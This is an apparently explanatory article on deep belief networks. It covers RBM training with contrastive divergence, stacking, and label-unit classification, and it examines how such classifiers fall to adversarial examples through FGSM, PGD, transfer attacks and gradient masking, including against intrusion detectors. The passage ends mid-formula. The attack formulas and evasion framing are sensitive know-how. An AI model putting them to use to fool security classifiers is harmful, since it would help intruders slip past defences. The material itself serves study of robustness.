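# Deep belief networks as classifiers and their vulnerability to adversarial attacks

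## What deep belief networks and adversarial inputs are

A deep belief network (DBN) is a neural network with several layers that learns in two stages. In the first stage, it receives unlabelled inputs, such as images of handwritten digits, and its layers learn one after another to model the data they receive. In the second stage, which is usual but optional, the network learns to classify from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have studied such inputs mostly on other kinds of neural network, and little of this work covers DBNs.

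### Neural classifiers

A neural network consists of simple computing units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A unit with two inputs computes

h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

In a DBN, σ is usually the logistic sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid is close to a straight line around z = 0 and flattens out, or saturates, far from 0 (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, 2015), and both properties matter for attacks.

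The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, z_K of these units into probabilities, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j), and the network outputs the class with the highest probability. A loss function J(x, y) measures how badly these probabilities fit the correct label y of the input x. The common choice is −log p_y, which is near zero when the correct class has nearly all the probability and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Each training step uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the units of each layer connect to all units of the next. A convolutional neural network (CNN) instead applies the same small filters across an image.

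Such a network is a discriminative classifier, which maps an input directly to class probabilities, p(y | x), without modeling what inputs normally look like. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts most predictive models as discriminative, meaning they learn only a decision boundary. A generative model describes the inputs themselves, p(x). With one such model per class, Bayes' rule gives a generative classifier, p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y), which picks the class whose model explains the input best. Given a picture of a shoe, a discriminative digit classifier still has to divide its probability among the ten digits, while a generative one also shows that no digit explains the picture well.

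A DBN used as a classifier gets its weights from modelling the inputs. After the second stage, however, it usually computes class probabilities layer by layer, exactly as an MLP does, and no longer uses its model of the inputs.

### Deep belief networks, then and now

A DBN is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), which are two-layer probabilistic networks with connections between the layers but none within them. The hidden units of each trained RBM supply the data for the next. Hinton, Osindero and Teh derived this way of training the network one layer at a time in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006). A belief net describes data as the product of hidden causes. When there are many densely connected causes, it is hard to infer which ones produced a given input, because evidence for one makes competing causes less likely. Layer-by-layer training got around this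 problem. Hinton (2005) reports that the algorithm he started from struggled with more than a few thousand parameters, while the new one trained three hidden layers with 1.7 million connections. The resulting model classified handwritten digits about as well as the best discriminative methods of the day. Layer-by-layer training also needed no labels and gave backpropagation a much better starting point than random weights.

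DBNs lost this advantage when larger labelled datasets, faster hardware and units that saturate less made it practical to train deep networks directly on labels. CNNs and later architectures then displaced them in most uses. DBNs are still used in applied work, notably to detect intrusions into computer networks. In *Network Intrusion Detection Based On Deep Learning Method*, Alhajim (2025) uses a DBN to extract features from traffic records, passes the features to an MLP, and reports average accuracies of 98.19% and 98.17% on two standard datasets. Intruders have a reason to fool such detectors, so the vulnerability of DBNs to adversarial attacks still matters.

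### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

Studying adversarial examples requires a limit on how much an input may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which an adversarial example for an input x is any x′ that the classifier gets wrong and that satisfies D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a distance and ε is the perturbation budget. Most work on images uses the maximum norm, ‖x′ − x‖∞, so no pixel may change by more than ε, though all may change at once.

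Other distance measures lead to different attacks. Papernot and colleagues limited how many features could change but let each one change a lot. Their attack made LeNet, an early CNN for digits, assign inputs to a wrong class chosen by the attacker 97.10% of the time, while altering 4.02% of the pixels on average. Success rates under the two kinds of budget can't be compared, and even under the same norm, the meaning of ε depends on the scale of the features. A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range if pixels run from 0 to 1, but only about a thousandth of it if they run from 0 to 255.

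Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that small changes can fool a classifier because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit has n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, shifts the unit's sum by εmn. With 784 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 19.6, enough to push a sigmoid from one end of its range to the other. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so a typical shift is about 0.7. The attacker's shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. This effect does not require a highly nonlinear model, and linear classifiers suffer from it too.

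### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, either the class probabilities or just the final label, and has to find a harmful change by trying inputs. Even so, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

Attackers can also succeed with very few queries because adversarial examples often transfer. An input that fools one model frequently fools another with a different architecture or different training data. The attacker can therefore train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to create adversarial examples, and send those to the target. Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer between two digit classifiers, one of which they had trained to resist attacks. Examples made against the ordinary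 network caused a 19.6% error rate on the resistant one, and examples made against the resistant network caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one. Testing a DBN on examples made against an MLP is a useful check because they can expose weaknesses that attacks using the DBN's own gradients miss.

Carlini and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims robustness assume a white-box attacker, one with full knowledge of the model. A model that resists such an attacker also resists less informed ones, but the reverse does not hold.

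### One-step and many-step attacks

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Backpropagation can just as easily compute the gradient with respect to the input, ∇x J(x, y), while the weights stay fixed. This gradient tells the attacker, for every pixel, which direction makes the classifier's output worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, spends the whole budget on one step in those directions:

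x′ = x + ε·sign(∇x J(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient component, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the full ε. At ε = 0.25, on digits with pixels between 0 and 1, this one step made a simple softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, which is deeper and much more accurate, misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

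For logistic regression FGSM is exact, and no other change within the budget does more damage. For a network with hidden layers it is a guess, because the slope at x need not hold a distance ε away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects the guess as it goes. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

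x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α·sign(∇x J(x^t, y)) ),

where α is a step size smaller than ε and Π projects the result back into the allowed set. Under the maximum norm, the projection just clips every feature to within ε of its original value. The attack usually begins at a random point inside the allowed set, and a careful evaluator runs it from several. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, from which they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. There are exceptions. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) mentions a defence that fell only after 10,000 restarts.

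These attacks are used to estimate robust accuracy at ε, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every change within the budget. Any attack short of an exhaustive search tries only some of those changes, so it gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 9,800 of 10,000 test digits correctly, and FGSM then fools it on 5,000 of those 9,800. Its robust accuracy is at most 48%, and it may be zero, because FGSM tries only one altered version of each digit and a better attack might succeed on the remaining 4,800. The limit can be very loose for a one-step attack, which is a particular problem when comparing networks. If FGSM leaves one network at 60% accuracy and another at 40%, the first may be more robust, or it may merely have a loss surface on which a single step fails to find a change that fools it.

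Carlini and colleagues say that FGSM's inventors wanted to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, never meant it as a strong test, and that nobody should use it as the only one. FGSM is still the most widely used adversarial evaluation in the literature, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), which describes PGD as substantially stronger.

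### Gradient masking and adversarial training

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients mislead or stall an attack, so the model looks robust although adversarial examples exist within the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on a form of masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially. The symptoms of masking they list include one-step attacks beating many-step attacks, black-box attacks beating white-box ones, and a much larger ε failing to raise the attacker's success rate. Masking can also occur in models that were not designed to resist attacks. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 1/4 and almost vanishes once the unit saturates, so a gradient that passes through several sigmoid layers may be too small to guide an attack.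 DBNs usually consist of sigmoid units, so a failed gradient attack on a DBN should be checked for masking.

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, generating new examples as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM examples to cut the maxout network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images left the error at 86% or above. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples instead and kept more than 89% accuracy on digits under the strongest attacks they tried. NIST notes that adversarial training requires extra computation and usually lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs.

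### Digits and network records

Most of these experiments use MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each digit is a grey image of 28×28 pixels, or 784 numbers, normally scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because nearly all pixels are close to 0 or 1, people can still read the digits easily after each pixel changes by as much as 0.25, so Goodfellow and colleagues considered changes of that size fair. MNIST is also an easy dataset. When a defence was said to be secure on both MNIST and a harder dataset, Athalye and colleagues tested it only on the harder one.

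Intrusion detectors work on tabular data. In KDD Cup 1999 and its cleaned-up successor NSL-KDD, the two datasets Alhajim used, each row describes one network connection by features such as its duration, its protocol and the number of bytes sent each way, and a label marks it as normal traffic or a kind of attack. The budget ε fits such data badly because a protocol, unlike a pixel's shade, cannot be changed by a small amount, and because many features depend on one another. NIST cites two studies in which methods designed for continuous data produced records that no real traffic could match. The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack.

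### Modelling first, classifying second

Learning to model the input first might make a classifier harder to fool, because a network that has learned what digits look like could base its decisions on strokes and loops and ignore faint pixel patterns that no pen produces. But a fine-tuned DBN is still an MLP in how it maps inputs to outputs, and only its training differs. Goodfellow and colleagues were sceptical early on, stating in their introduction that pre-training does not significantly reduce vulnerability. Papernot and colleagues expected their attack to work on networks trained without labels too, but left the detailed study to others.

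## How a deep belief network is trained without labels

The first training stage builds a DBN's model of the inputs from RBMs. An RBM has a layer of visible units v, which hold an input such as the pixels of a digit, and a layer of hidden units h, which become feature detectors during training. In the basic version, every unit is either 0 or 1. Each visible unit i connects to each hidden unit j through a weight W_ij that is the same in both directions.

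### Energy and free energy

An RBM gives every joint state of its units a number, the energy:

E(v, h) = −b·v − c·h − vᵀWh.

Here b holds the biases of the visible units and c those of the hidden units. A positive weight between two units lowers the energy of states in which both are on. Energies turn into probabilities through

p(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h)) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(−E(v, h)) over all v and h,

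so states with low energy are probable. The constant Z, known as the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of an input alone is the sum over everything the hidden units could be doing, p(v) = Σ_h p(v, h).

Because no connections run within a layer, the hidden units are independent of one another for a given v, and the visible units are independent of one another for a given h. Both conditional distributions therefore factorise into one sigmoid per unit:

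P(h_j = 1 | v) = σ(c_j + Σ_i v_i W_ij)

P(v_i = 1 | h) = σ(b_i + Σ_j W_ij h_j).

A layer of an ordinary sigmoid network computes the same formula as the RBM's upward pass, so the RBM's weights can later serve as a layer of an MLP.

The missing connections also make the sum over hidden states easy. With 500 hidden units there are 2^500 such states, but for a given v each hidden unit just contributes a factor of its own, equal to 1 when it is off and exp(c_j + (vᵀW)_j) when it is on. The sum of e^(−E(v, h)) over all h is then e^(b·v) multiplied by one term (1 + exp(c_j + (vᵀW)_j)) for each hidden unit. Minus the logarithm of this product is the free energy of the input:

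F(v) = −b·v − Σ_j log(1 + exp(c_j + (vᵀW)_j)), with p(v) = e^(−F(v)) / Z.

For example, suppose an RBM has two visible units with biases of 0, one hidden unit with a bias of −3, and two weights of 2. The free energy is −log(1 + e^1) = −1.31 for the input (1, 1), −log(1 + e^(−1)) = −0.31 for (1, 0) or (0, 1), and −log(1 + e^(−3)) = −0.05 for (0, 0). Z is 7.50, so the probabilities are 0.50 for (1, 1), 0.18 each for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0.14 for (0, 0). Without the hidden unit, all four inputs would have probability 0.25. The hidden unit comes on with probability 0.73 when both visible units are on, 0.27 when one is, and 0.05 when neither is, so it works as a detector for the pair.

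Computing F(v) takes time proportional to the number of hidden units, but Z usually takes too long to compute. Comparing the probabilities of two inputs under the same RBM doesn't require Z, because it cancels. In *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2010) uses this to detect overfitting by comparing the average free energy of the training data with that of held-out data every few passes. A growing gap means the RBM is overfitting. Free energies from two different RBMs can't be compared this way, because each RBM has its own unknown Z.

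### Why the exact gradient is out of reach

Training should make the training inputs probable, which means raising the average of log p(v) over them. Since log p(v) = −F(v) − log Z, the slope with respect to a weight has two parts:

∂ log p(v) / ∂W_ij = v_i P(h_j = 1 | v) − P(v_i = 1, h_j = 1).

The first part of the gradient takes only one upward pass from the training input to compute, and following it lowers that input's free energy. The second part is the probability that visible unit i and hidden unit j are both on when the network runs freely with no input. Following it raises the free energy of inputs that are currently probable under the model. Without this second part, training could lower the free energy of every input at once and learn nothing. Learning stops when each pair of units is on together as often, on average, with training inputs as when the network runs freely.

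Computing the second part exactly requires summing over every state of the network. Factorising the sum removes one of the two layers, but the number of terms still grows exponentially with the size of the smaller layer, as Tieleman (2008) notes in *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient*. With 25 hidden units there are 2^25 hidden states, about 34 million, and Tieleman could calculate the exact likelihood of his test data in about two hours. A network with 500 hidden units, a normal size for digits, has about 3 × 10^150 hidden states.

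Alternating Gibbs sampling can estimate the second part of the gradient. It draws all hidden units given the visible ones, then all visible units given the hidden ones, and repeats. If the chain runs long enough, its states are samples from the model, and counting how often units i and j are on together gives the estimate. But as weights grow during training, the chain moves between different kinds of input more and more slowly, so it must run longer. Running a new long chain for every weight update would take far too much computation.

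### One step of contrastive divergence

In 2002 Hinton proposed a shortcut, contrastive divergence, which starts the chain at a training input and stops it almost immediately. The version with a single step, CD-1, goes like this in the recipe that Hinton recommends:

1. Set the visible units to a training input and compute the probability of each hidden unit.
2. Draw a 0 or a 1 for each hidden unit from that probability.
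3. Compute the probability of each visible unit from these binary hidden states. The result is the reconstruction.
4. Compute the hidden probabilities again, this time from the reconstruction.
5. Change each weight by ΔW_ij = η(⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_recon), where η is the learning rate and the angle brackets stand for averages over a small batch of training inputs.

Take one weight and one training input. The visible unit is on, v = 1, and the hidden unit has probability 0.8. After the random draw, the hidden layer reconstructs the visible unit at 0.6, and from the reconstruction the hidden unit gets probability 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.1,

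Δw = 0.1 × (1 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.42) = 0.038.

The weight rises because the two units were active together more strongly on the data than on the reconstruction. The same rule raises the visible bias by 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04 and the hidden bias by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.01. All three changes lower the energy of the state in which both units are on, and the next reconstruction of this input should be slightly closer to 1. If the reconstruction already matched the input and gave the same hidden probabilities, the weight would not change.

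Hinton insists on the random draw in step 2 because it limits the information each hidden unit can pass to the visible layer. A binary unit can transmit at most one bit, whereas a unit that passed down its exact probability could transmit a real number. This limit keeps the RBM from simply copying its input. In step 4 nothing further depends on the hidden states, so probabilities are fine there and reduce the noise.

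CD-1 roughly reduces the difference between two distances, KL(P⁰‖P^∞) − KL(P¹‖P^∞). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, P⁰ is the distribution of the data, P¹ that of the one-step reconstructions, and P^∞ that of the model. The match is only approximate because the rule leaves out one awkward term of this difference's gradient. Although the rule works in practice, Hinton reports that Sutskever and Tieleman showed it doesn't follow the gradient of any function.

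### How good a model it produces

CD-1 starts its chain at a training input and takes one step, so it raises the energy only of states one step from the data. If the model also gives high probability to a region far from any digit, CD-1 never corrects that error. Tieleman let an RBM trained with CD-1 run freely, and the samples it generated were not convincing digits, though some vaguely resembled a three.

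*On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks* (Salakhutdinov and Murray, 2008) measured how the number of contrastive divergence steps used in training affects how well an RBM models the data. It estimated the normalizing constant Z by annealed importance sampling, which starts from an RBM with all weights at zero, whose Z is known exactly, and moves through thousands of intermediate models to the trained RBM. On RBMs small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates of log Z from 100 runs were off by at most about 1. The paper then compared RBMs with 500 hidden units trained on MNIST by the average log-probability they gave a test digit, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The average was −125.5 with one step (CD-1), −105.5 with three steps, and −86.3 with a schedule that rose gradually from one step to 25. The 20-nat difference between the first two means that the three-step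 model makes a typical test digit about 500 million times as probable as the CD-1 model does. These log-probabilities may be slightly too high because the method tends to underestimate Z, but that bias is far too small to explain the differences between the models.

Persistent contrastive divergence takes less computation than running longer chains. Tieleman keeps one chain for each input in a batch, runs the chains throughout training, and never resets them to the data. Each chain takes one more step after every weight update. Because one update changes the model only slightly, the chains stay close to samples from the current model, and over time they can move far from the data and reach regions that CD-1 misses. On MNIST, this method was better than both CD-1 and ten-step contrastive divergence at modelling and classifying the digits. Each update took about as long as a CD-1 update, while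 a ten-step update took about four times as long. The method needs small learning rates and long training. On a larger problem, 1,024-pixel outlines of horses, it had too little training time, and ten-step contrastive divergence did better. Tieleman and Hinton, in *Using Fast Weights to Improve Persistent Contrastive Divergence*, later sped up the chains with an extra set of weights that learn and decay quickly.

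Another of Tieleman's experiments used an unlimited supply of artificial images of triangles and rectangles. Every method did best with some weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, even though unlimited data removes the risk of overfitting. The best setting for CD-1 was about twelve times as strong as that for the persistent version. Small weights let the Markov chain move quickly, so a single step better approximates a long run. The choice of training rule therefore influences how large the weights of a DBN become, and weight size helps determine how far a small change to the input propagates through the network.

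Despite this, CD-1 is still used for DBNs, and there is a decent argument for keeping it. According to Hinton, CD-1 makes the hidden units retain most of the information in the input, which the next layer needs. He suggests that when labelled fine-tuning comes afterwards, fitting the input model less closely may save time. This is sensible advice for accuracy, but it weakens the hope that a DBN resists attacks because it has learned what digits look like, since a DBN trained with CD-1 may have learned this rather badly.

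### Inputs that are not binary

MNIST pixels are nearly binary, so treating a grey value of 0.9 as a 90% probability that the pixel is on does little harm. This interpretation fails for natural images, as Hinton and colleagues concede. It also fails for network traffic features, because a value such as a connection's duration is not a probability, even when scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The usual solution is a Gaussian visible unit, which can take any real value. The term for the visible biases in the energy changes from −b·v to a quadratic one, and every input enters in units of its own standard deviation s_i:

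E(v, h) = Σ_i (v_i − b_i)² / (2s_i²) − c·h − Σ_ij (v_i / s_i) W_ij h_j.

Learning s_i with CD-1 is difficult, so Hinton advises rescaling every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 before training and fixing s_i at 1. The hidden units still use sigmoids, the reconstruction of a visible unit becomes b_i + Σ_j W_ij h_j, and the free energy becomes ½ Σ_i (v_i − b_i)² − Σ_j log(1 + exp(c_j + (vᵀW)_j)). After this rescaling, a perturbation budget ε on the network's inputs is measured in standard deviations of each feature.

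Gaussian units are harder to train than binary ones. In a binary RBM, the learning signal for a weight always lies between −1 and 1, but a Gaussian reconstruction has no upper limit, so one extreme value can produce a very large signal for every weight attached to that unit. Hinton recommends a learning rate ten to a hundred times smaller and suspects that some failures in the literature came from ignoring this. Features such as the protocol, which take one of K unordered values, need a softmax unit, which is a group of K binary units with exactly one on. The learning rule for the weights stays the same.

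### Stacking

One RBM gives one layer of features. To get a deep network, Hinton and colleagues train a series of RBMs from the bottom up:

1. Train an RBM on the data and keep its weights W¹ fixed from then on.
2. Run every training input through it and record the activities of the hidden units.
3. Train a second RBM that treats these recorded activities as its visible data.
4. Repeat for as many layers as desired.

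Their digit network had 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 500 units each and a top layer of 2,000 units. Training each RBM took 30 passes through the training images, or a few hours on a processor of the time. Only the last RBM used labels, which it received through extra visible units alongside the features from the layer below. A DBN trained only on unlabelled data omits these units.

It is not obvious that the second RBM should improve anything, since all it ever receives is the output of the first. The reason lies in how an RBM splits up the probability of an input:

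p(v) = Σ_h p(h) p(v | h).

The weights W¹ determine both p(v | h), which describes how a set of features produces an image, and p(h), which describes how likely each combination of features is. An RBM uses the same weights for both, and its p(h) usually doesn't exactly match the distribution of feature combinations that real digits produce. Stacking keeps p(v | h) and replaces p(h) with a model that the second RBM has learned from those combinations.

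### The bound and its conditions

Hinton and colleagues proved that this replacement can only help, under certain conditions. Let Q(h | v) be the hidden probabilities that the first RBM computes from an input. For any model p(h) placed on top,

log p(v) ≥ Σ_h Q(h | v) [log p(h) + log p(v | h)] + H(Q),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures how spread out it is. The two sides are equal when Q is the true distribution of the hidden units given v.

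The second RBM starts with the transposed weights of the first, W² = (W¹)ᵀ, so it implies the same p(h) as the first. The model is therefore unchanged, Q is still exact, and the bound equals log p(v). W¹ stays fixed while the second RBM is trained, so Q(h | v), p(v | h) and H(Q) stay fixed too, and only the term Σ_h Q(h | v) log p(h) can change. This term is the log-probability that the second RBM gives to hidden states drawn from Q, and training on those states raises it. Since the bound equalled log p(v) before this training, raising it ensures that log p(v) can't end up below where it started.

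The guarantee is weaker for a third layer. By then Q is only an approximation, so the bound starts below the true log-probability, log p(v). Training still raises the bound, but log p(v) may fall.

The proof assumes that each new RBM starts from the transposed weights of the one below, so the second hidden layer must have as many units as the input. It also assumes full maximum-likelihood training of each RBM, and even then the guarantee covers only the expected change in the bound on the training data. In practice, DBNs meet hardly any of these conditions. A network with layers of 784, 500, 500 and 2,000 units can't start from transposed weights, and Salakhutdinov and Murray say that they typically don't use that starting point. Training uses contrastive divergence instead of maximum likelihood, and Hinton and colleagues say this "voids the guarantee". They also passed the hidden probabilities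 up to the next RBM as data, although the derivation requires binary states sampled from those probabilities. They still find it reassuring that extra layers would help if each were trained with enough patience.

The theorem doesn't cover the networks people actually train, so Salakhutdinov and Murray's measurements are a better guide to what a second layer adds. They added a second layer of 2,000 units to each of their RBMs with 500 hidden units. The average log-probability of a test digit rose from −125.5 to at least −100.6 for the model trained with CD-1, and from −105.5 to at least −98.3 for the one trained with three steps of contrastive divergence. For the model trained with up to 25 steps, it went from −86.3 to −86.2, a change well within the error of about 2 nats. Starting that model's second layer from the transposed weights, as the proof requires, gave −86.0, which is also no clear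 gain. These results suggest that a second layer improves the model mainly when the first layer is poorly trained.

### The finished network

People often picture a DBN as a pile of RBMs. That describes the training, but the model that comes out has a different structure. With three hidden layers, it gives a joint state the probability

p(v, h¹, h², h³) = p(v | h¹) p(h¹ | h²) p(h², h³).

Only the top two layers still form an RBM, with connections in both directions. All connections below them run downwards. This follows from the stacking argument, in which each lower RBM keeps only its rule for turning features into the layer beneath, while the layers above determine which features are likely. To generate a digit, the network runs many steps of Gibbs sampling between the top two layers, then makes a single pass down to the pixels. Hinton and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations between samples.

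Classification needs the opposite direction, from pixels to features, which the model doesn't define directly. A DBN therefore uses the trained weights in reverse, computing h¹ from v with one matrix product and a sigmoid per unit, then h² from h¹ in the same way, and so on. This upward computation is exact in a single RBM but only approximate in a DBN, because the true distribution of h¹ given v also depends on the layers above h¹, and the hidden units are no longer independent of one another given v.

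Hinton and colleagues illustrate the error with a house that jumps, either because of an earthquake or because a truck hit it. Both causes are very rare, and either one alone explains the jump well enough, so almost certainly exactly one of them happened, with a probability of about one half for each. An approximation that treats the causes as independent can also give each a probability of one half, but it then gives a probability of one quarter that both happened and one quarter that neither did. The upward pass of a DBN makes this kind of error whenever two features are alternative explanations for the same pixels.

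To reduce the damage, Hinton and colleagues then separated the upward weights from the downward ones and adjusted all the layers together. In an upward pass, the network infers features from a real image, and the downward weights learn to reproduce each layer from the one above. In a downward pass, the network generates an image, and the upward weights learn to recover the features that produced it. For their digit network, this took 300 passes through the data and most of a week. A DBN that goes straight from stacking to labelled fine-tuning skips this step.

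Even after this training, information about the image flows only upward through the lower layers during recognition. Feedback from above happens only between the top two layers, which Hinton and colleagues list among the limitations of their model. If a few altered pixels switch on the wrong features in h¹, no later step checks whether those features make sense together. The DBN contains a model that could, in principle, do this check, but the quick upward pass doesn't use it.

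### What the training rewards

This stage aims to raise the probability of the training inputs. A digit label carries about 3.3 bits of information, while an image takes far more bits to specify, so each training image constrains the weights much more tightly than its label could. According to Hinton, it can be reasonable to fit a million weights to 10,000 images of 1,000 pixels each, which would be far too many weights to learn from the labels alone. The features have to account for the entire image, not just the few pixels that happen to separate a 4 from a 9.

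Features learned without labels also have to account for slant, stroke width and position, which have little to do with the class. The lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* raise the objection that many features will be useless for any particular classification task, and answer that the useful ones will be much more useful than raw pixels. That is a good answer for accuracy, but the useless features remain in the network, and a classifier trained on top can still give them weight.

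The label y does not appear in log p(v), so assigning every training digit a random class would produce exactly the same first-stage weights. Nothing in this stage therefore penalises a label that flips under a small change to the input. Suppose v′ is a slightly altered copy of a digit v. If both look like digits, the model can give both a high probability, and the training objective doesn't depend on whether a later decision boundary runs between them. If v′ doesn't look like a digit, a good model will give it a higher free energy, but v′ enters the objective only through one of the 2^784 terms in Z. Under CD-1, even that term has no direct effect unless v′ is sampled as a reconstruction. Reconstructions are drawn at random from the model's predictions of the image, whereas an attacker searches for the change that does most damage to the classifier, which doesn't exist yet at this stage.

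## How the trained layers become a classifier or a detector

After the first training stage, a DBN has several layers of features but no classifier. Researchers add one in three ways. Some add label units to the top RBM, so that it models features and labels together. Most copy the weights into a feed-forward network, put a softmax layer on top and fine-tune the whole network by backpropagation. Others freeze the features and use them as input to a separate classifier. Researchers call all three DBNs, but only the version with label units uses the generative model itself to classify.

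### Label units and the lowest free energy

Hinton and colleagues used label units in their digit network. Its top RBM has 500 visible units for features and ten for the digits 0 to 9. Exactly one label unit is on at a time, and the RBM learns which features and labels occur together.

To classify a new image, the network computes the features in one upward pass, tries all ten labels in turn, and picks the label with the lowest free energy. Let v be the features that reach the top RBM, U_jy the weight between hidden unit j and the label unit for class y, and d_y the bias of that label unit. Then

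F(v, y) = −b·v − d_y − Σ_j log(1 + exp(c_j + (vᵀW)_j + U_jy))

p(y | v) = e^(−F(v, y)) / Σ_k e^(−F(v, k)).

All classes share one RBM, so Z and b·v cancel in the class probabilities. The probabilities are therefore exact for the top RBM, although in a DBN the features v come from the approximate upward pass. Larochelle and Bengio (2008) point out in *Classification using Discriminative Restricted Boltzmann Machines* that the probabilities can also be computed efficiently, because the sums (vᵀW)_j are the same for every class. In the digit network, these sums take a million multiplications, and each label then adds only one number per hidden unit.

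The RBM in the earlier example has two visible units, each connected with a weight of 2 to one hidden unit with a bias of −3. It can classify inputs if we add label units for classes A and B, with biases of 0 and weights of 2 and −2 to the hidden unit. For the input (1, 1), the hidden unit contributes a factor of 1 + e³ = 21.09 under A and 1 + e^(−1) = 1.37 under B, so class A has a probability of 21.09 / 22.46 = 0.94. For (0, 0), the factors are 1.37 and 1.01, and class A has a probability of 0.58.

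Dividing by the sum over classes removes any sign that an input is implausible. An image that resembles no digit has a high free energy with all ten labels, yet the ten probabilities still add up to 1. The usual decision rule ignores the sum Σ_k e^(−F(v, k)), which is proportional to the probability that the top RBM assigns to the features. A designer could reject images for which this sum is very small.

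A related design trains a separate RBM for each class, each with its own unknown normalizing constant Z. With few classes, one can learn these constants from labelled data by fitting a softmax model to the free energies, with one adjustable parameter per class in place of log Z.

Hinton and colleagues also tried drawing random binary states in the upward pass, as the theory prescribes. This raised the error rate by about half a percentage point, and choosing the label by a few steps of Gibbs sampling instead of by free energy raised it by almost one point. For their published results, they passed up the probabilities instead. That version is deterministic and smooth, so an attacker can compute the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels.

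### How well label units classify digits

After layer-by-layer training, the digit network misclassified 2.49% of the MNIST test images. Adjusting all the layers together reduced this to 1.39%, and further training on the full set of 60,000 images reduced it to a final 1.25%. All of the weight updates were designed to make images and their labels more probable together, rather than to reduce classification errors directly.

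The best comparable MLP had an error rate of 1.51%, and a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin, had 1.4%. Larochelle and Bengio consider differences of 0.2 points statistically significant on this test set. By that standard, the DBN was significantly better than the MLP but not significantly better than the support vector machine. None of these methods used the arrangement of the pixels, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not have changed their results. A CNN, which does use the arrangement, had already achieved an error rate of 0.95%.

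Larochelle and Bengio measured how much the training objective matters when the form of the classifier stays the same. They trained single RBMs with label units directly on the pixels, using three objectives: the generative objective, log p(v, y); the discriminative objective, log p(y | v); and a hybrid that added the generative objective, weighted by 0.01, to the discriminative one. They also trained two MLPs with one hidden layer, one starting from the weights of an RBM and the other from random weights.

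| Source | Network | Training objective | MNIST test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues | DBN with label units, layer by layer only | Generative | 2.49% |
| Hinton and colleagues | The same DBN after all training | Generative | 1.25% |
| Larochelle and Bengio | RBM with label units | Generative | 3.39% |
| Larochelle and Bengio | RBM with label units | Discriminative | 1.81% |
| Larochelle and Bengio | RBM with label units | Hybrid | 1.28% |
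| Larochelle and Bengio | MLP started from RBM weights | Generative, then discriminative | 1.41% |
| Larochelle and Bengio | MLP started from random weights | Discriminative | 1.93% |

The purely generative RBM did worst, even with 6,000 hidden units against 500 for the discriminative one. Only a small part of its objective concerns the label, so it can model images well and still confuse a 4 with a 9. Adding a small generative term to the discriminative objective, as the hybrid does, cut the error by half a percentage point. The term acts as a regulariser, limiting how closely the network can fit chance patterns in the training set. On a smaller dataset of 9,578 newsgroup messages, generative training beat discriminative training, and the hybrid beat both.

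The measured benefit of pre-training depends on the MLP used for comparison. Larochelle and Bengio cut error from 1.93% to 1.41% by starting from RBM weights, but Hinton and colleagues list an MLP that reached 1.53% from random weights with a single hidden layer and careful training. That is only 0.12 points above the pre-trained network's error, though the comparison is rough because the two papers used different numbers of training images.

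### Unrolling the stack into a feed-forward network

Most DBN classifiers have no label units in an RBM. Their designers keep the upward pass and discard the rest of the generative model. With h⁰ = v for the input, each layer computes

h^k = σ(c^k + h^(k−1) W^k),

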